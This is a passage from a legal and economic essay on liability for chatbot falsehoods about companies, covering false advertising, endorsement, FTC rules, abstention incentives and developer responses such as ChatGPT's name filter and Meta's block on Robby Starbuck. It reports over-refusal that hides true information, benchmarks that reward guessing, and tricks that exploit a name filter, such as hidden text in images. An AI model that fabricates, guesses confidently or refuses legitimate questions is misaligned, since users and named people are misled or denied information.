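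Brindlemark could argue that free answers advertise the chatbot itself, because good ones persuade people to subscribe. The *Cohere* judge accepted a similar argument when she held that a free trial used the publishers' names in commerce. But she was deciding a trademark claim, and a use in commerce need not be commercial advertising. In *Hein v. Mai* (2026), which Tushnet also reports, a Kansas court was reluctant to treat free information as a sales effort. A genealogist had listed a rival researcher as a contributor on his free website, which she said falsely implied that they worked together. He advertised paid tours elsewhere, but the court found their connection to the listing too remote. A chatbot company is far more commercial than the genealogist was, though the connection between a ladder answer and a subscription is also weak.

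The wording of the statute creates a different problem for a false endorsement suit over the Vostrel answer. The false endorsement provision covers confusion about the defendant's own affiliations and about another firm's approval of "his or her goods, services, or commercial activities". The false advertising provision adds "or another person's". A developer that wrongly tells users that Brindlemark endorses Vostrel confuses them about Vostrel's hooks rather than the developer's own service, so it is not liable for false endorsement. Vostrel benefits, but it has not used Brindlemark's name, so it is not liable either unless it repeats the claim.

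The claim would be much stronger if the chatbot said Brindlemark had partnered with the developer. CNN complains of this kind of statement in its suit over Perplexity's Comet Plus.

### An answer beside a paid advertisement

Suppose a labelled advertisement for a competing stepladder appears below the hinge answer. The advertisement contains nothing false, and the competitor isn't liable for the answer because it didn't write it. The developer earns money from the page, but a newspaper article doesn't become advertising because the newspaper prints an advertisement beside it.

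The developer's position depends on its answers actually being separate from the advertising. OpenAI's system uses the conversation to choose advertisements, so a false answer about weak hinges could make a competitor's advertisement more likely to appear. The developer could then profit from the mistake, but the advertiser would still have no control over the answer. If internal documents showed that advertisers could influence the answers, the answers would look more like advertising.

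Some advertisers already seek such influence. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the British advertising trade body IPA, describes pages that *TIME* has created for AI systems to read, which include information that brands pay for. The page may carry a "sponsored" label, but a chatbot can drop it when summarizing the page. Perplexity has reportedly blocked this material. A competitor that paid for a false statement about the T6 on such a page would be advertising, and the missing label would make the deception worse. The developer would have a better defence because somebody else supplied the claim.

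If the false hinge claim were in the advertisement itself, the competitor would be liable for false advertising. The Lanham Act shields innocent publishers of other people's paid advertisements from damages, so Brindlemark could normally get only an order that the developer stop showing the advertisement. That protection applies less clearly where the developer's AI helped write the advertisement. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced that businesses could create advertisements with a few prompts. If the tool added the hinge claim on its own, the developer would look like a co-author and might be liable along with the business that approved the text.

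### A shopping assistant that earns commission

The operator of a shopping assistant earns 5% of each sale. The assistant tells a shopper to avoid the $140 T6 ladder because its hinges crack, and recommends a $180 one instead. The shopper buys it, and the operator earns $9 instead of $7.

The operator is probably liable for false advertising if the assistant tells enough shoppers the same false claim. The answer names specific products and encourages a purchase, and the operator earns a commission if the shopper buys. A seller who misdescribes goods by accident is still liable, so Brindlemark would not have to show that the commission caused the error, even if the operator argued that it ranks products only by relevance and that nobody would invent a defect for $2.

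Courts have allowed similar claims against supposedly neutral advisers. In *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021), a guide to nutritional supplements presented itself as independent, but one manufacturer allegedly paid the guide's author secretly for top ratings. The Ninth Circuit held that the guide could plausibly be commercial speech. Because most authors hope to earn something from their work, the court asked whether money was the main reason for the ratings.

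Tushnet also reports *Cedar Communities v. Caring* (2025). Caring runs a website that refers families to homes for older people and earns a commission from homes in its network. Cedar's home was not in the network, but Caring listed it prominently, with what Cedar called a fake photograph and a phony rating. People who clicked to arrange a tour reached Caring's staff, who allegedly steered them to homes that paid. A Georgia federal court refused to dismiss the suit in November 2025.

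A shopping assistant could likewise list Brindlemark as a participating seller and then direct interested shoppers elsewhere. If it did, Brindlemark could add a false endorsement claim, because shoppers would be confused about Brindlemark's connection with the operator's service.

### A rival's own chatbot

Brindlemark's easiest case would be against a competing ladder maker whose website has an AI assistant that invents the hinge claim when a customer asks how the competitor's ladder compares with the T6. The assistant exists to promote the competitor's products, and the false statement sends customers directly from Brindlemark to the competitor. The competitor would be liable even if it didn't know about the error, just as it would be if it had printed the claim in good faith in a brochure.

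Brindlemark would still have to show that the claim reached more than a handful of customers. This is likely to become a common dispute. PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026) reports that retailers are adding shopping agents to their own websites rather than leaving conversations with shoppers to outside chatbots. A small merchant that installs one may not realize that the agent makes things up and that the merchant is responsible for what it tells customers.

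The developer of the underlying model has a better defence. Under *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a supplier is responsible for a customer's trademark infringement if it encourages the infringement or keeps supplying someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing. Courts that extend this rule to false advertising would probably not hold the developer liable until somebody told it about the hinge claim. After that, it would risk liability if it kept supplying the same assistant without a correction.

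### A customer who publishes an invented endorsement

A roofing shop asks a chatbot to write a product page for Vostrel's hooks. The draft includes the line "Recommended by Brindlemark Ladders", which the chatbot made up. The shop publishes the page without checking it.

The shop is liable for false endorsement if buyers are likely to believe the line. It used Brindlemark's name to sell its own stock, so its conduct fits the wording of the statute. It cannot defend itself by saying that software wrote the text or that it believed the endorsement was real. *Rogers* would not help much either, because a line on a product page exists to sell the product.

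False advertising is a less certain claim. The line concerns Brindlemark's approval, and Oetken wrote that most courts reject attempts to treat false claims of permission as false advertising. He also cited an exception, *Trackman v. GSP Golf* (2024), in which a company was accused of falsely saying that the owners of well-known golf courses had licensed their trademarks to it. The judge there allowed the claim because customers might see the licences as endorsements of the company's virtual versions of the courses.

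Even if Brindlemark lost no ladder sales, the court could order the shop to remove the line and perhaps to hand over its profits. If the shop had sold 400 packs of hooks at a profit of $9 each, Brindlemark could claim at most $3,600 in profits. The Supreme Court held in *Romag v. Fossil* (2020) that a plaintiff can recover profits without proving wilful infringement, although the defendant's state of mind remains important. An honest shop that removed the line immediately might pay nothing.

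The chatbot's developer is unlikely to be liable to Brindlemark. It gave the draft to one customer, the shop, which decided to publish it, and the developer had no reason to know about the invented line. The shop might want the developer to cover its losses, but their contract may well make the shop responsible for checking the output.

### The FTC's rule against impersonating businesses

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a rule that covers some of the same conduct. Since April 2024, the rule has prohibited anyone in commerce from falsely posing as a business or misrepresenting an affiliation with one, in a way that matters to consumers. Affiliation includes endorsement and sponsorship. Brindlemark can report a violation but cannot sue under the rule.

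The FTC wrote the rule mainly to stop scammers who pretend to be a bank or a well-known company, but its text does not mention intent. It could therefore cover the roofing shop, which told customers that it was selling a product Brindlemark recommended. To get civil penalties, which can exceed $50,000 for each violation, the FTC must show that the company knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that its conduct was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. The FTC can seek refunds for consumers without proving this.

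The rule fits most unintended falsehoods by chatbots poorly. A chatbot that wrongly describes Brindlemark as Vostrel's partner is not posing as Brindlemark or claiming its own connection with the firm. An invented safety guide under Brindlemark's name comes closer to what the rule covers, as would a customer service bot that told callers it worked for Brindlemark. Even then, an agency with plenty of deliberate fraud to pursue would be unlikely to target a single mistake by a general-purpose chatbot.

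In February 2024 the FTC also proposed making companies liable for supplying goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, customers will use for impersonation. Under such a provision, a developer would be at risk if it kept serving a known scammer, but at much less risk if its model had invented an endorsement, at least until someone reported the endorsement.

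## What liability rules reward: answering, checking or declining

A developer that wants to pay less over false statements about companies can make its system's answers more accurate, have it flag uncertain answers, stop it from discussing companies, or change nothing and settle the occasional claim. The liability rule affects which of these is cheapest, so two rules that compensate Brindlemark equally well could lead to very different chatbots.

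### How sure a system has to be before answering pays

A small model with invented numbers shows the trade-off. A user asks a chatbot about a company, and the chatbot's answer has probability p of being right. A correct answer is worth V to the developer. Saying "I don't know" is worth a smaller amount, A, because the user came for an answer. A false answer costs the developer L, the average liability across all false answers, including the great majority that never lead to a claim. For example, V might be one cent. If one false answer in a million leads to a case costing $90,000, L is nine cents.

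Answering earns pV − (1 − p)L on average, which beats abstaining when

p > (A + L) / (V + L)

Let V be 1 and A be 0.2. With no liability, the developer does best if the chatbot answers whenever it is more than 20% likely to be right. If L is 1, the threshold rises to 60%, and if L is 9, it rises to 92%.

A high threshold also suppresses true answers. Suppose 100 answers about companies are each 80% likely to be true. With L at 9, the developer would withhold them all, preventing about 20 falsehoods and losing about 80 truths. That may be the right choice if each falsehood does nine times as much damage as a truth does good. It is a bad choice if the damage is much smaller and L is high mainly because legal defense is expensive. L includes the burden that failed lawsuits place on defendants, which an essay from Middle Tennessee State University describes as significant.

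The calculation so far assumes that the developer collects the whole value of a correct answer, but in practice most of it goes to the user, who may pay nothing to learn which ladder to buy. Suppose the developer captures only a tenth, so that V is 0.1 and A is 0.02, while L stays at 1. The threshold for answering rises from 60% to about 93%. If a falsehood really does 1 unit of harm, the developer now withholds answers that are between 60% and 93% likely to be correct, although users and companies together would be better off with them.

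Full compensation can therefore lead chatbots to decline to answer too often. But most victims never sue, and some never find out what the chatbot said. If the developer captured a tenth of the value and also paid for only a tenth of the harm, the threshold would return to 60%. The two distortions would cancel out only by luck, but a rule that leaves some harm uncompensated doesn't necessarily make developers too careless.

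### The same trade-off in tests of language models

Kalai and colleagues, who showed that ordinary tests reward guessing, propose a scoring rule with the same structure. The test would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. Putting V = 1, A = 0 and L = t/(1 − t) into the formula above gives a threshold of exactly t. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 makes it worthwhile above 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

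Few tests work this way. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower under its instructions than a fair answer containing a hallucination. A developer that competes for high scores on these tests has a reason to build a model that guesses, even if guessing increases its legal risk.

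*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. That preference adds to the problem by lowering A in the model. With V and L both at 1, cutting A from 0.2 to 0 lowers the threshold from 60% to 50%.

Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely real-world harm from an error, but they consider this impractical for a test because the harm depends on the question, the product and the users. Courts have to estimate that harm anyway, case by case, so liability could provide the penalty that test designers can't. But liability is erratic and slow. *Walters* took almost two years to reach judgment, while a developer can see a test score the same day.

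A developer can apply a confidence threshold only if it knows how likely its system's answers are to be right. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley reported in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that training models on human ratings, which makes them more helpful and safer, also made their confidence estimates worse. If answers marked as 92% certain are right only 75% of the time, the developer will pay for about three times as many errors as it planned.

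### Better answers, honest hedges and silence

The best response to liability is for the system to gather more information before answering. If it searches court records before describing a lawsuit, the manager considering Brindlemark gets a correct answer and Brindlemark keeps the order.

When the system cannot find the answer, it can make a more modest statement. "I found no record of a lawsuit against Brindlemark" is probably true and tells the manager what evidence the system has. Saying "Brindlemark may have been sued over deposits" without any evidence still spreads the accusation, though in a softer form, and the manager might still cancel. Kalai and colleagues also mention leaving out uncertain details and asking the user a question as ways to signal doubt. Asking "Do you mean the Anna Mae's in Ontario or the one in Illinois?" might have prevented the false report about the Millbank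 bakery.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* says that perhaps the strongest argument for immunity is that AI output can be a valuable first stab at the user's own research. Hedged answers also fit this argument, because a tentative answer with a link gives the user somewhere to start. If the AI invents a lawsuit, there is no real case for the user to find, and a busy shopper won't look for one.

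Declining to answer protects companies from false statements but deprives people of information about them. A chatbot that declined every question about businesses would at least treat them all alike, but L depends on which company the answer names, so a developer has a stronger incentive to decline only when the company is likely to sue. With V at 1 and A at 0.2, suppose L is 0.1 for Brindlemark, which can't afford a lawyer, and 9 for a competitor that sues often. The thresholds are then 27% and 92%. If the system is 60% sure of an accusation against each firm, it will accuse Brindlemark and say nothing about the competitor, even if the competitor has a real record of keeping deposits.

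### Whether true criticism would disappear

Companies sue over false accusations, but they seldom sue over false praise of themselves and have no reason to sue over silence. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley warn that liability may therefore encourage systems that say only positive things about people, or nothing at all. They note that software could already tell positive from negative text with over 97% accuracy on a popular test, while checking facts automatically was much harder, so the easiest way to avoid defaming anyone was to filter out negative statements, true or false. As a result, they warn, people might never learn the truth about a sexual predator.

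If Google had responded to the complaint from Wolf River, a solar company, by no longer mentioning lawsuits against solar companies, Wolf River would have been protected, but homeowners would have lost a warning about the companies that Minnesota's attorney general had actually sued.

Germany's burden of proof makes the incentive stronger. A developer there has to consider whether it could prove a complaint in court, as well as whether the complaint is likely to be true. Many true stories about bad service have no better evidence than the kind of customer reviews that the Munich court rejected.

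The main reply is that checking may cost less than silence. To test this, take the same 100 answers, of which 80 are true, and add a check costing 0.05 per answer. Suppose it catches 18 of the 20 falsehoods but also blocks 4 true answers by mistake. Users then receive 76 truths, 2 falsehoods and 22 admissions of ignorance. The table shows what the developer earns in total:

| Situation | Answer everything | Check first | Decline everything |
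|---|---|---|---|
| V = 1, A = 0.2, L = 0 | 80 | 75.4 | 20 |
| V = 1, A = 0.2, L = 1 | 60 | 73.4 | 20 |
| V = 1, A = 0.2, L = 9 | −100 | 57.4 | 20 |
| V = 0.1, A = 0.02, L = 1 | −12 | 1.0 | 2 |

The check is worth its cost only once L passes about 0.26, and it remains far better than silence even when L is 9. The reply to the over-deterrence argument is strong in these cases, but it fails in the last row, where the developer captures little of the value of its answers and silence is slightly better than checking. If the check cost 0.03 instead of 0.05, checking would be better there, and the developer would earn about 3.

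The cost of checking therefore matters a lot. In 2023, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley warned that repeated rounds of revision could be too slow and expensive. Models have improved since then, and a developer doesn't need to check every sentence. If one answer in fifty accuses a named company of something, the developer can limit the expensive check to that 2%.

Checking will not preserve all true criticism, because some of it cannot be confirmed. A court filing is easy to confirm, but a former employee's forum post about cracked hinges may be true and also the only evidence, and a cautious system would probably leave it out. The system could still report that one person had made the complaint and link to the post, which is more honest than repeating the claim as fact or hiding it.

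### What each liability rule rewards

| Rule | When the developer pays | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Whenever a false answer causes harm | Checking, or silence where answers earn little |
| Negligence | When it skipped a reasonable precaution | Precautions that a court will recognise |
| Duty after notice | When it fails to act on a complaint | Quick action for companies that complain |
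| Immunity through disclaimers | Almost never | Warnings on the screen, with guessing as before |
| Trademark liability for using names | When a name misleads people about source or approval | Accurate labels, or leaving names out |

Strict liability and negligence differ most in the last row of the earlier table. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the two falsehoods its check misses, so it prefers to decline. Under negligence, a court that considered the check reasonable would not hold the developer liable for those two errors. The developer would then earn about 3 by checking and 2 by declining, so it would check. Users would get 76 true answers that they would not get under strict liability, but the companies harmed by the two errors would receive no compensation.

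That result assumes the court can identify the right precaution. Bambauer observes in *Negligent AI Speech* that people have always given one another bad advice and wrong information on a very large scale, and the law has never made them pay for all of it. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, her approach might lead courts to examine what a developer has done to find and reduce recurring harms. This would reward testing and record-keeping, but it could also reward procedures that look good in court and catch few errors, unless judges ask for evidence that they work.

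Rules based on what the developer knew create a worse incentive. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley warn that a developer may avoid checking its model's output, because once an employee discovers a false accusation, the developer is treated as knowing about it. Having staff correct the model's answers could increase the developer's liability in the same way. Henderson and his coauthors argue that a developer should not face greater liability for trying in good faith to remove false statements.

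If the duty begins only after notice, as Volokh proposes, L is close to zero until somebody complains and then rises sharply for that one claim. Large companies can pay staff to watch what chatbots say about them, but the rule would have done nothing for the Viridian Bookshop in the weeks before its owner learned of the false closure notice. The rule also gives AI providers a reason to accept complaints without investigating. If an investigation costs $40 in staff time and a lost answer costs a cent, blocking the answer is cheaper when fewer than about 4,000 users would ask for it. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley point out that people have abused copyright takedown notices, and they want safeguards against companies using unsupported complaints to hide the truth.

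If a disclaimer always defeated liability, L would fall to nearly zero and the threshold would return to 20%. Developers would then have a reason to improve their warnings rather than their answers. According to a Jotwell review of Volokh's work, a warning in the terms of use does not defeat liability under existing law if a reasonable reader would still take the answer as factual. The court in *Walters* gave warnings more weight, but the reader in that case was unusually well informed.

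Trademark liability makes some uses of a company's name risky, which gives a developer a reason to stop its system from presenting invented text as a *Guardian* article. That change improves the product. But if the system can't tell real attributions from invented ones, the developer may remove both, and readers will no longer know where a true statement came from. Nominative fair use makes this less likely because it generally protects accurate citations, but the developer may have to go to court to prove that it applies.

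American law uses several of these rules at once. The developer of a free chatbot risks liability under the negligence rule if the chatbot falsely accuses Brindlemark of fraud, but the trade libel rule keeps L close to zero for the hinge claim. If a shopping assistant that earns commission makes the hinge claim, its operator may be strictly liable. A free chatbot's developer that followed these incentives exactly would check accusations of dishonesty carefully and product claims hardly at all, even though a false product claim may reduce a small manufacturer's sales more.

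### Proposals for making AI systems tell the truth

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose rules that would set these incentives more deliberately. They suggest that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that systems of the time ought to have recognised as too likely to be false. Certifiers would test a system before release, and adjudicators would judge disputed statements afterwards. The standard would start low enough to keep most uses of AI affordable, then rise as the technology improved.

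The proposed standard depends on whether a statement is true, not whether the system believes it. If developers rewarded a system for useful falsehoods and tested only its honesty, it might come to believe the falsehoods and so pass the test. The standard also doesn't depend on harm, because harm is expensive to trace. This would help a business like the Viridian Bookshop, whose losses are hard to trace.

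Evans and colleagues say less about silence. They allow systems to decline to comment, for example to protect someone's privacy, so a chatbot that never discussed companies could meet the standard perfectly. They worry more about political capture of the certifiers and adjudicators, and note that powerful organisations often dislike true statements about themselves. They give the example of a corporation with a poor environmental record, which might find it easier to influence one adjudicator than to silence every newspaper.

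In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) are more concerned with "careless speech" than with outrageous inventions. They use the term for confident answers with small errors, missing context or a slanted choice of sources. The AI answer that left out the "Wednesdays only" condition of a Missouri restaurant's pizza offer fits this description. Each mistake does little damage, so hardly anybody sues, but the effects accumulate. In a statement published by the University of Oxford (2024), Wachter said that current incentives favour limiting developers' liability and maximising profit over making the technology more truthful.

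European product liability law would not fill the gap. The European Union has extended its rules to software, including AI, but Wachter and colleagues explain that the draft they examined covered losses from death, injury, damaged property or lost data, which would not include a cancelled order for ladders. They propose a new legal duty to minimise careless speech, which would require developers to draw on a wider range of sources, report publicly on how they make their models more truthful and involve the public in contentious cases. This would reward better knowledge more directly than a damages claim does. But it is harder to say when a developer would have done enough, because the duty concerns its methods and the harm is so diffuse.

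Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley want courts to stop considering state of mind when an AI system produces a false statement. A developer would be liable only if it had not used standard practices to reduce the risk, and following recognised best practices would give it a safe harbour. They reject strict liability because it could shut down a promising industry. Under their proposal, a famous company suing over a false statement would no longer have to prove actual malice. An American court would first have to accept that the First Amendment allows this change, and the *Walters* court applied the ordinary actual malice rule to ChatGPT.

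More recent proposals disagree about how many errors the law should tolerate. Lidsky and Daves argue in *Inevitable Errors* that defamation law should leave "breathing space" for hallucinations, as it does for some human mistakes. In return, developers would have to warn users about hallucinations and keep search records for a limited time. Those that complied would be treated as distributors, like the bookseller in Volokh's comparison. For a falsely accused business, the records are the most useful part of the proposal because they could show who had read the accusation. But the proposal gives developers little reason to prevent the first error.

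Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, take nearly the opposite view. They welcome the Munich ruling and would accept the loss of services that can't survive liability for their output. They calculate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, from an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, but Xu and colleagues got one for only about 14% of the trending searches they ran. At that rate, the figure would still be roughly 2,200 a second.

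Their main argument is that a company would be liable if its human writers made the same mistakes, and that excusing AI would reward companies for replacing people. This is a persuasive argument against special immunity for AI, but it doesn't support liability for every error, because an American newspaper usually doesn't have to pay for an honest and reasonable mistake about a private company.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes new AI-specific rules. He argues that legislators can't predict how the technology will develop, that large companies will shape the rules in their own favour, and that ordinary tort law can adapt case by case. His objection applies well to a fixed list of best practices, which might protect a developer who runs an outdated check. But case law also takes time. Until there are more rulings, developers have to guess L, and a nervous developer may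 guess too high and suppress true answers.

### How insurance and contracts change the incentive

Insurance reduces the part of L that the developer pays. If an insurer covers nine-tenths of each claim, an L of 9 becomes 0.9, and the threshold for answering falls from 92% to 58%. The developer then has less reason to check, unless the insurer raises its premium after errors or requires checks as a condition of cover. An exclusion for AI-generated statements would bring the threshold back to 92%. Without cover, a very large developer could pay most claims out of its own funds, but a small shop with an AI sales assistant might stop it from discussing competitors.

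Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) advises companies to compare their particular risks with their insurance cover, including media, professional, cyber, and directors' and officers' policies. A company can't assume that a policy written for its employees' mistakes also covers AI-generated statements.

Terms of use protect developers less than they appear to. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) observes that developers' terms make users responsible for the output, and calls it absurd that users should be liable if a model systematically defamed a public figure. Such terms can settle whether OpenAI or its user pays, but Brindlemark never agreed to them and can still sue the developer. They can reduce L when the injured company is also a customer. Jeffery Battle's claim, for example, went to arbitration because of his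 old Microsoft account.

Contracts between businesses can shift the cost back to the developer. Bloomberg Government reports that business customers demand indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses if they are sued for defamation. An indemnity gives the developer a reason to improve the model even when the injured company sues only the customer that used it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accidents to argue that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. If several parties could each reduce it, any party that faces no liability will do too little. The paper notes that the person who approves the final output may face liability while the designer of the faulty retrieval system does not.

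An indemnity does not help Brindlemark if the shop has no money and the court holds each defendant liable only for its own share. Suppose a shop's assistant repeats the hinge claim and costs Brindlemark $7,000 in profit. A court finds the shop 70% at fault and the developer 30%, and the shop goes bankrupt. Brindlemark collects $2,100 from the developer and loses the rest. Under joint and several liability, it could collect the full $7,000 from the developer.

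*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, recommends joint and several liability for harm caused by generative AI. It concludes that jurors are unlikely to invent fault by an innocent company so that the victim gets paid, which is one concern about the rule. It argues that the rule would encourage companies of all sizes to make their models safer and to insure against the remaining harm, and that these benefits would justify slower deployment. For the developer in this example, L would more than triple, which makes checking more attractive, but also declining if the assistant earns very little from each answer.

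## How developers have changed what models say about companies and people

Developers have tried most of the available responses to false statements, including blocking names, withdrawing products, training models to decline to answer and comparing answers with sources. Showing that liability caused these changes is harder, because companies rarely explain why they changed a chatbot, and legal threats, bad press and political pressure may come at the same time. The best clues are the timing of the change, any explanation the developer gave, and whether people who never threatened to sue got the same treatment.

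### Blocking a name

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". It broke off with a message such as "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the session. The names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter that stops output containing a listed name before the user sees it. The model could still write the names, and did so for programmers who used it through OpenAI's developer interface.

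The block on Hood's name suggests a concern about legal risk, because he is the Australian mayor who threatened to sue over ChatGPT's false bribery story. According to Ars Technica, the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and the first block on a name may date from then.

The other names fit this pattern less well. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley, a law professor, and cited a *Washington Post* article that never existed. Turley wrote about it but did not sue, and he said OpenAI never contacted him. Mark Walters did sue, but his name did not stop the chatbot from responding. OpenAI may have feared that blocking his name during the lawsuit would look like an admission, although American evidence rules generally prevent a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove earlier negligence.

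Privacy law is another possible explanation. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Deccan Herald said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy", and the company said that a tool had flagged David Mayer by mistake. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that Scorza's block may have followed a request under European data protection law, but treats the explanations for all the names as speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in a comment on Techdirt that the filter began with the Hood settlement. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI built the filter after a defamation threat and later used it for privacy requests. Fear of defamation suits alone does not explain most of the list, but legal risk more broadly probably does.

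A name filter also blocks true answers, because it checks only for the name. Hood had exposed the bribery, but a user who asked ChatGPT about him could not learn that. The filter can't tell apart people who share a name, so a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have got help sorting a class list. If Google had blocked "Anna Mae's", it would have suppressed both the false report that the Ontario bakery was closing and the true report about the one in Illinois.

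Even a company with a unique name could lose more from having its name blocked than from the falsehood. Suppose 2,000 people a month see Brindlemark in a chatbot's list of good stepladders, and 40 of them buy one, for a total profit of $1,400. An invented accusation appears in ten other answers and costs the firm five sales, or $175. Blocking the name would cost it the $1,400, eight times as much.

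Name filters are also easy to abuse. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, stopped ChatGPT by putting "David Mayer" in faint type inside a picture of an equation, and a user might not see why it stopped. Ars Technica suggests that a website could include a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from processing its pages. A competitor could keep ChatGPT from processing Brindlemark's pages by posting a blocked name in a customer review on the firm's site.

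OpenAI also considers individual requests to keep particular information about a person out of ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, the person needs to supply links to the chats, reasons and proof of identity. OpenAI weighs the person's public role, the accuracy and age of the information, and the public's interest in it, including whether it helps users assess someone's professional services. It doesn't independently investigate disputed facts, so a court decision or similar document makes a request much stronger.

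The legal cause is clear here because the page refers to privacy laws throughout. Those laws cover people, and the page describes no equivalent route for companies. A self-employed carpenter could ask OpenAI to suppress a false claim that they had been convicted of a crime, but Brindlemark would have to write to the legal department with no assurance that it would act.

### Meta's block on Robby Starbuck's name

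The link between a legal threat and a block is clearest in Meta's dispute with the activist Robby Starbuck. In *Robert Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Starbuck (2025) alleges that Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, placed him at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. He says he was at home in Tennessee that day, and that he learned of the chatbot's claim on August 5, 2024, after a stranger posted a screenshot on X. His lawyer immediately wrote to Meta's chief legal officer, enclosing screenshots.

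Four days later, an email from a Facebook support address suggested that he contact "the party responsible for posting the content". That advice makes sense when a Facebook user has posted a lie, but Meta's own system had generated this content. On August 23 Meta's outside lawyer said the company had made "enhancements" and considered the matter closed.

According to Starbuck, Meta AI was still repeating the riot story to a relative and a colleague in December. By April 2025, questions about him on Meta AI's website got the reply "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now."

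Starbuck alleges that this block failed. When he asked the chatbot who had changed the diversity policies of IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply, it gave his name, and when he asked his next question, it repeated the riot story. He says the block also did not stop Meta AI's voice feature on Facebook and Instagram, which told a colleague that Starbuck had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and had promoted Holocaust denial. When Starbuck asked it whether he was fit to be around children, it suggested that the authorities consider removing his parental rights.

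These are allegations in a complaint, but Meta conceded the main point. The Hill's *Meta executive apologizes after conservative activist Robby Starbuck sues* reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologized publicly and wrote that the earlier fix "didn't address the underlying problem". Deseret News (2025) describes the refusals as temporary.

A chatbot's refusal to discuss a person or company can itself harm them. Starbuck argues that people who see such a refusal will wonder what he did to get his name banned. Similarly, if a chatbot discusses four ladder makers but declines to discuss Brindlemark, a purchasing manager may suspect something worse than the truth.

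Other chatbots did better by looking for evidence. The complaint includes a true answer from ChatGPT, where Meta's website gave none. ChatGPT reported no credible evidence that Starbuck was at the Capitol, and its listed sources included a database of more than 1,500 riot defendants, court dockets and news reports. The question had become easier by then, because ChatGPT could find Starbuck's public denial of the story.

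Meta settled Robby Starbuck's lawsuit in August 2025. As part of the settlement, Starbuck agreed to advise the company on preventing bias in its AI, Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. The lawsuit clearly led to this measure, but the measure addresses political bias, which has little to do with why a search summary confuses a solar company with a lender. Nina Brown, a media law expert quoted in The Daily Upside's *When AI Hallucinations Amount to Defamation, Who’s Liable?*, expects technology companies to try to settle any claim they might lose. If Brown is right, plaintiffs with good lawyers may get individual remedies, but courts may issue few rulings that show developers what to change for everyone else.

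### Google's withdrawal of Gemma from AI Studio

Gemma is a family of Google models that anyone can download and run. On October 29, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn told a Senate hearing that Gemma had generated false child rape allegations against Starbuck, along with a claim that she had defended him. The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma's response when asked whether she had been accused of rape. It had generated a story about a state trooper during a 1987 campaign for the Tennessee Senate, with links to supposedly supporting articles. She had run in 1998, there had been no such accusation, and the links led to error pages or unrelated news.

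On October 31 Google announced that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. According to VentureBeat, Google said this was "to prevent confusion", because non-developers had been asking the model factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface.

Blackburn's letter very likely prompted the announcement, which came one day later. The episode is better evidence that developers respond to political pressure than that they respond to defamation law. As a senator, Blackburn could question Google's executives in public and write laws that affect the company. To win a defamation suit, she would have had to prove actual malice, and The Daily Upside noted that she had not sued.

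The withdrawal did little to stop the falsehoods. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) quotes a second letter, in which the senator pointed out that developers had already built Gemma into hundreds of applications. Google cannot recall those copies. The Next Web (2026) reports that Gemma had passed 400 million downloads by April 2026, when Google released Gemma 4 and made its larger versions available in AI Studio.

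Blackburn also reported that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She took this as proof that the harm was avoidable. One question is not enough to prove that, and a small model like Gemma, which people can run on their own computers, cannot store as many facts as a large one. But plaintiffs in negligence cases look for this kind of comparison, in which the same company offers a safer design. Google could reply that Gemma has other uses, such as summarizing a document that the user supplies, but it would still need to explain why it didn't train Gemma to decline questions about crimes by real people.

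### Apple's false headlines under the BBC's name

In January 2025, Apple suspended a feature that summarized notifications from iPhone apps. The feature had harmed the BBC by attributing invented words to it. Some BBC readers received a summary saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. This was false, and the BBC had never reported it. The summary appeared beside the BBC's logo, according to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

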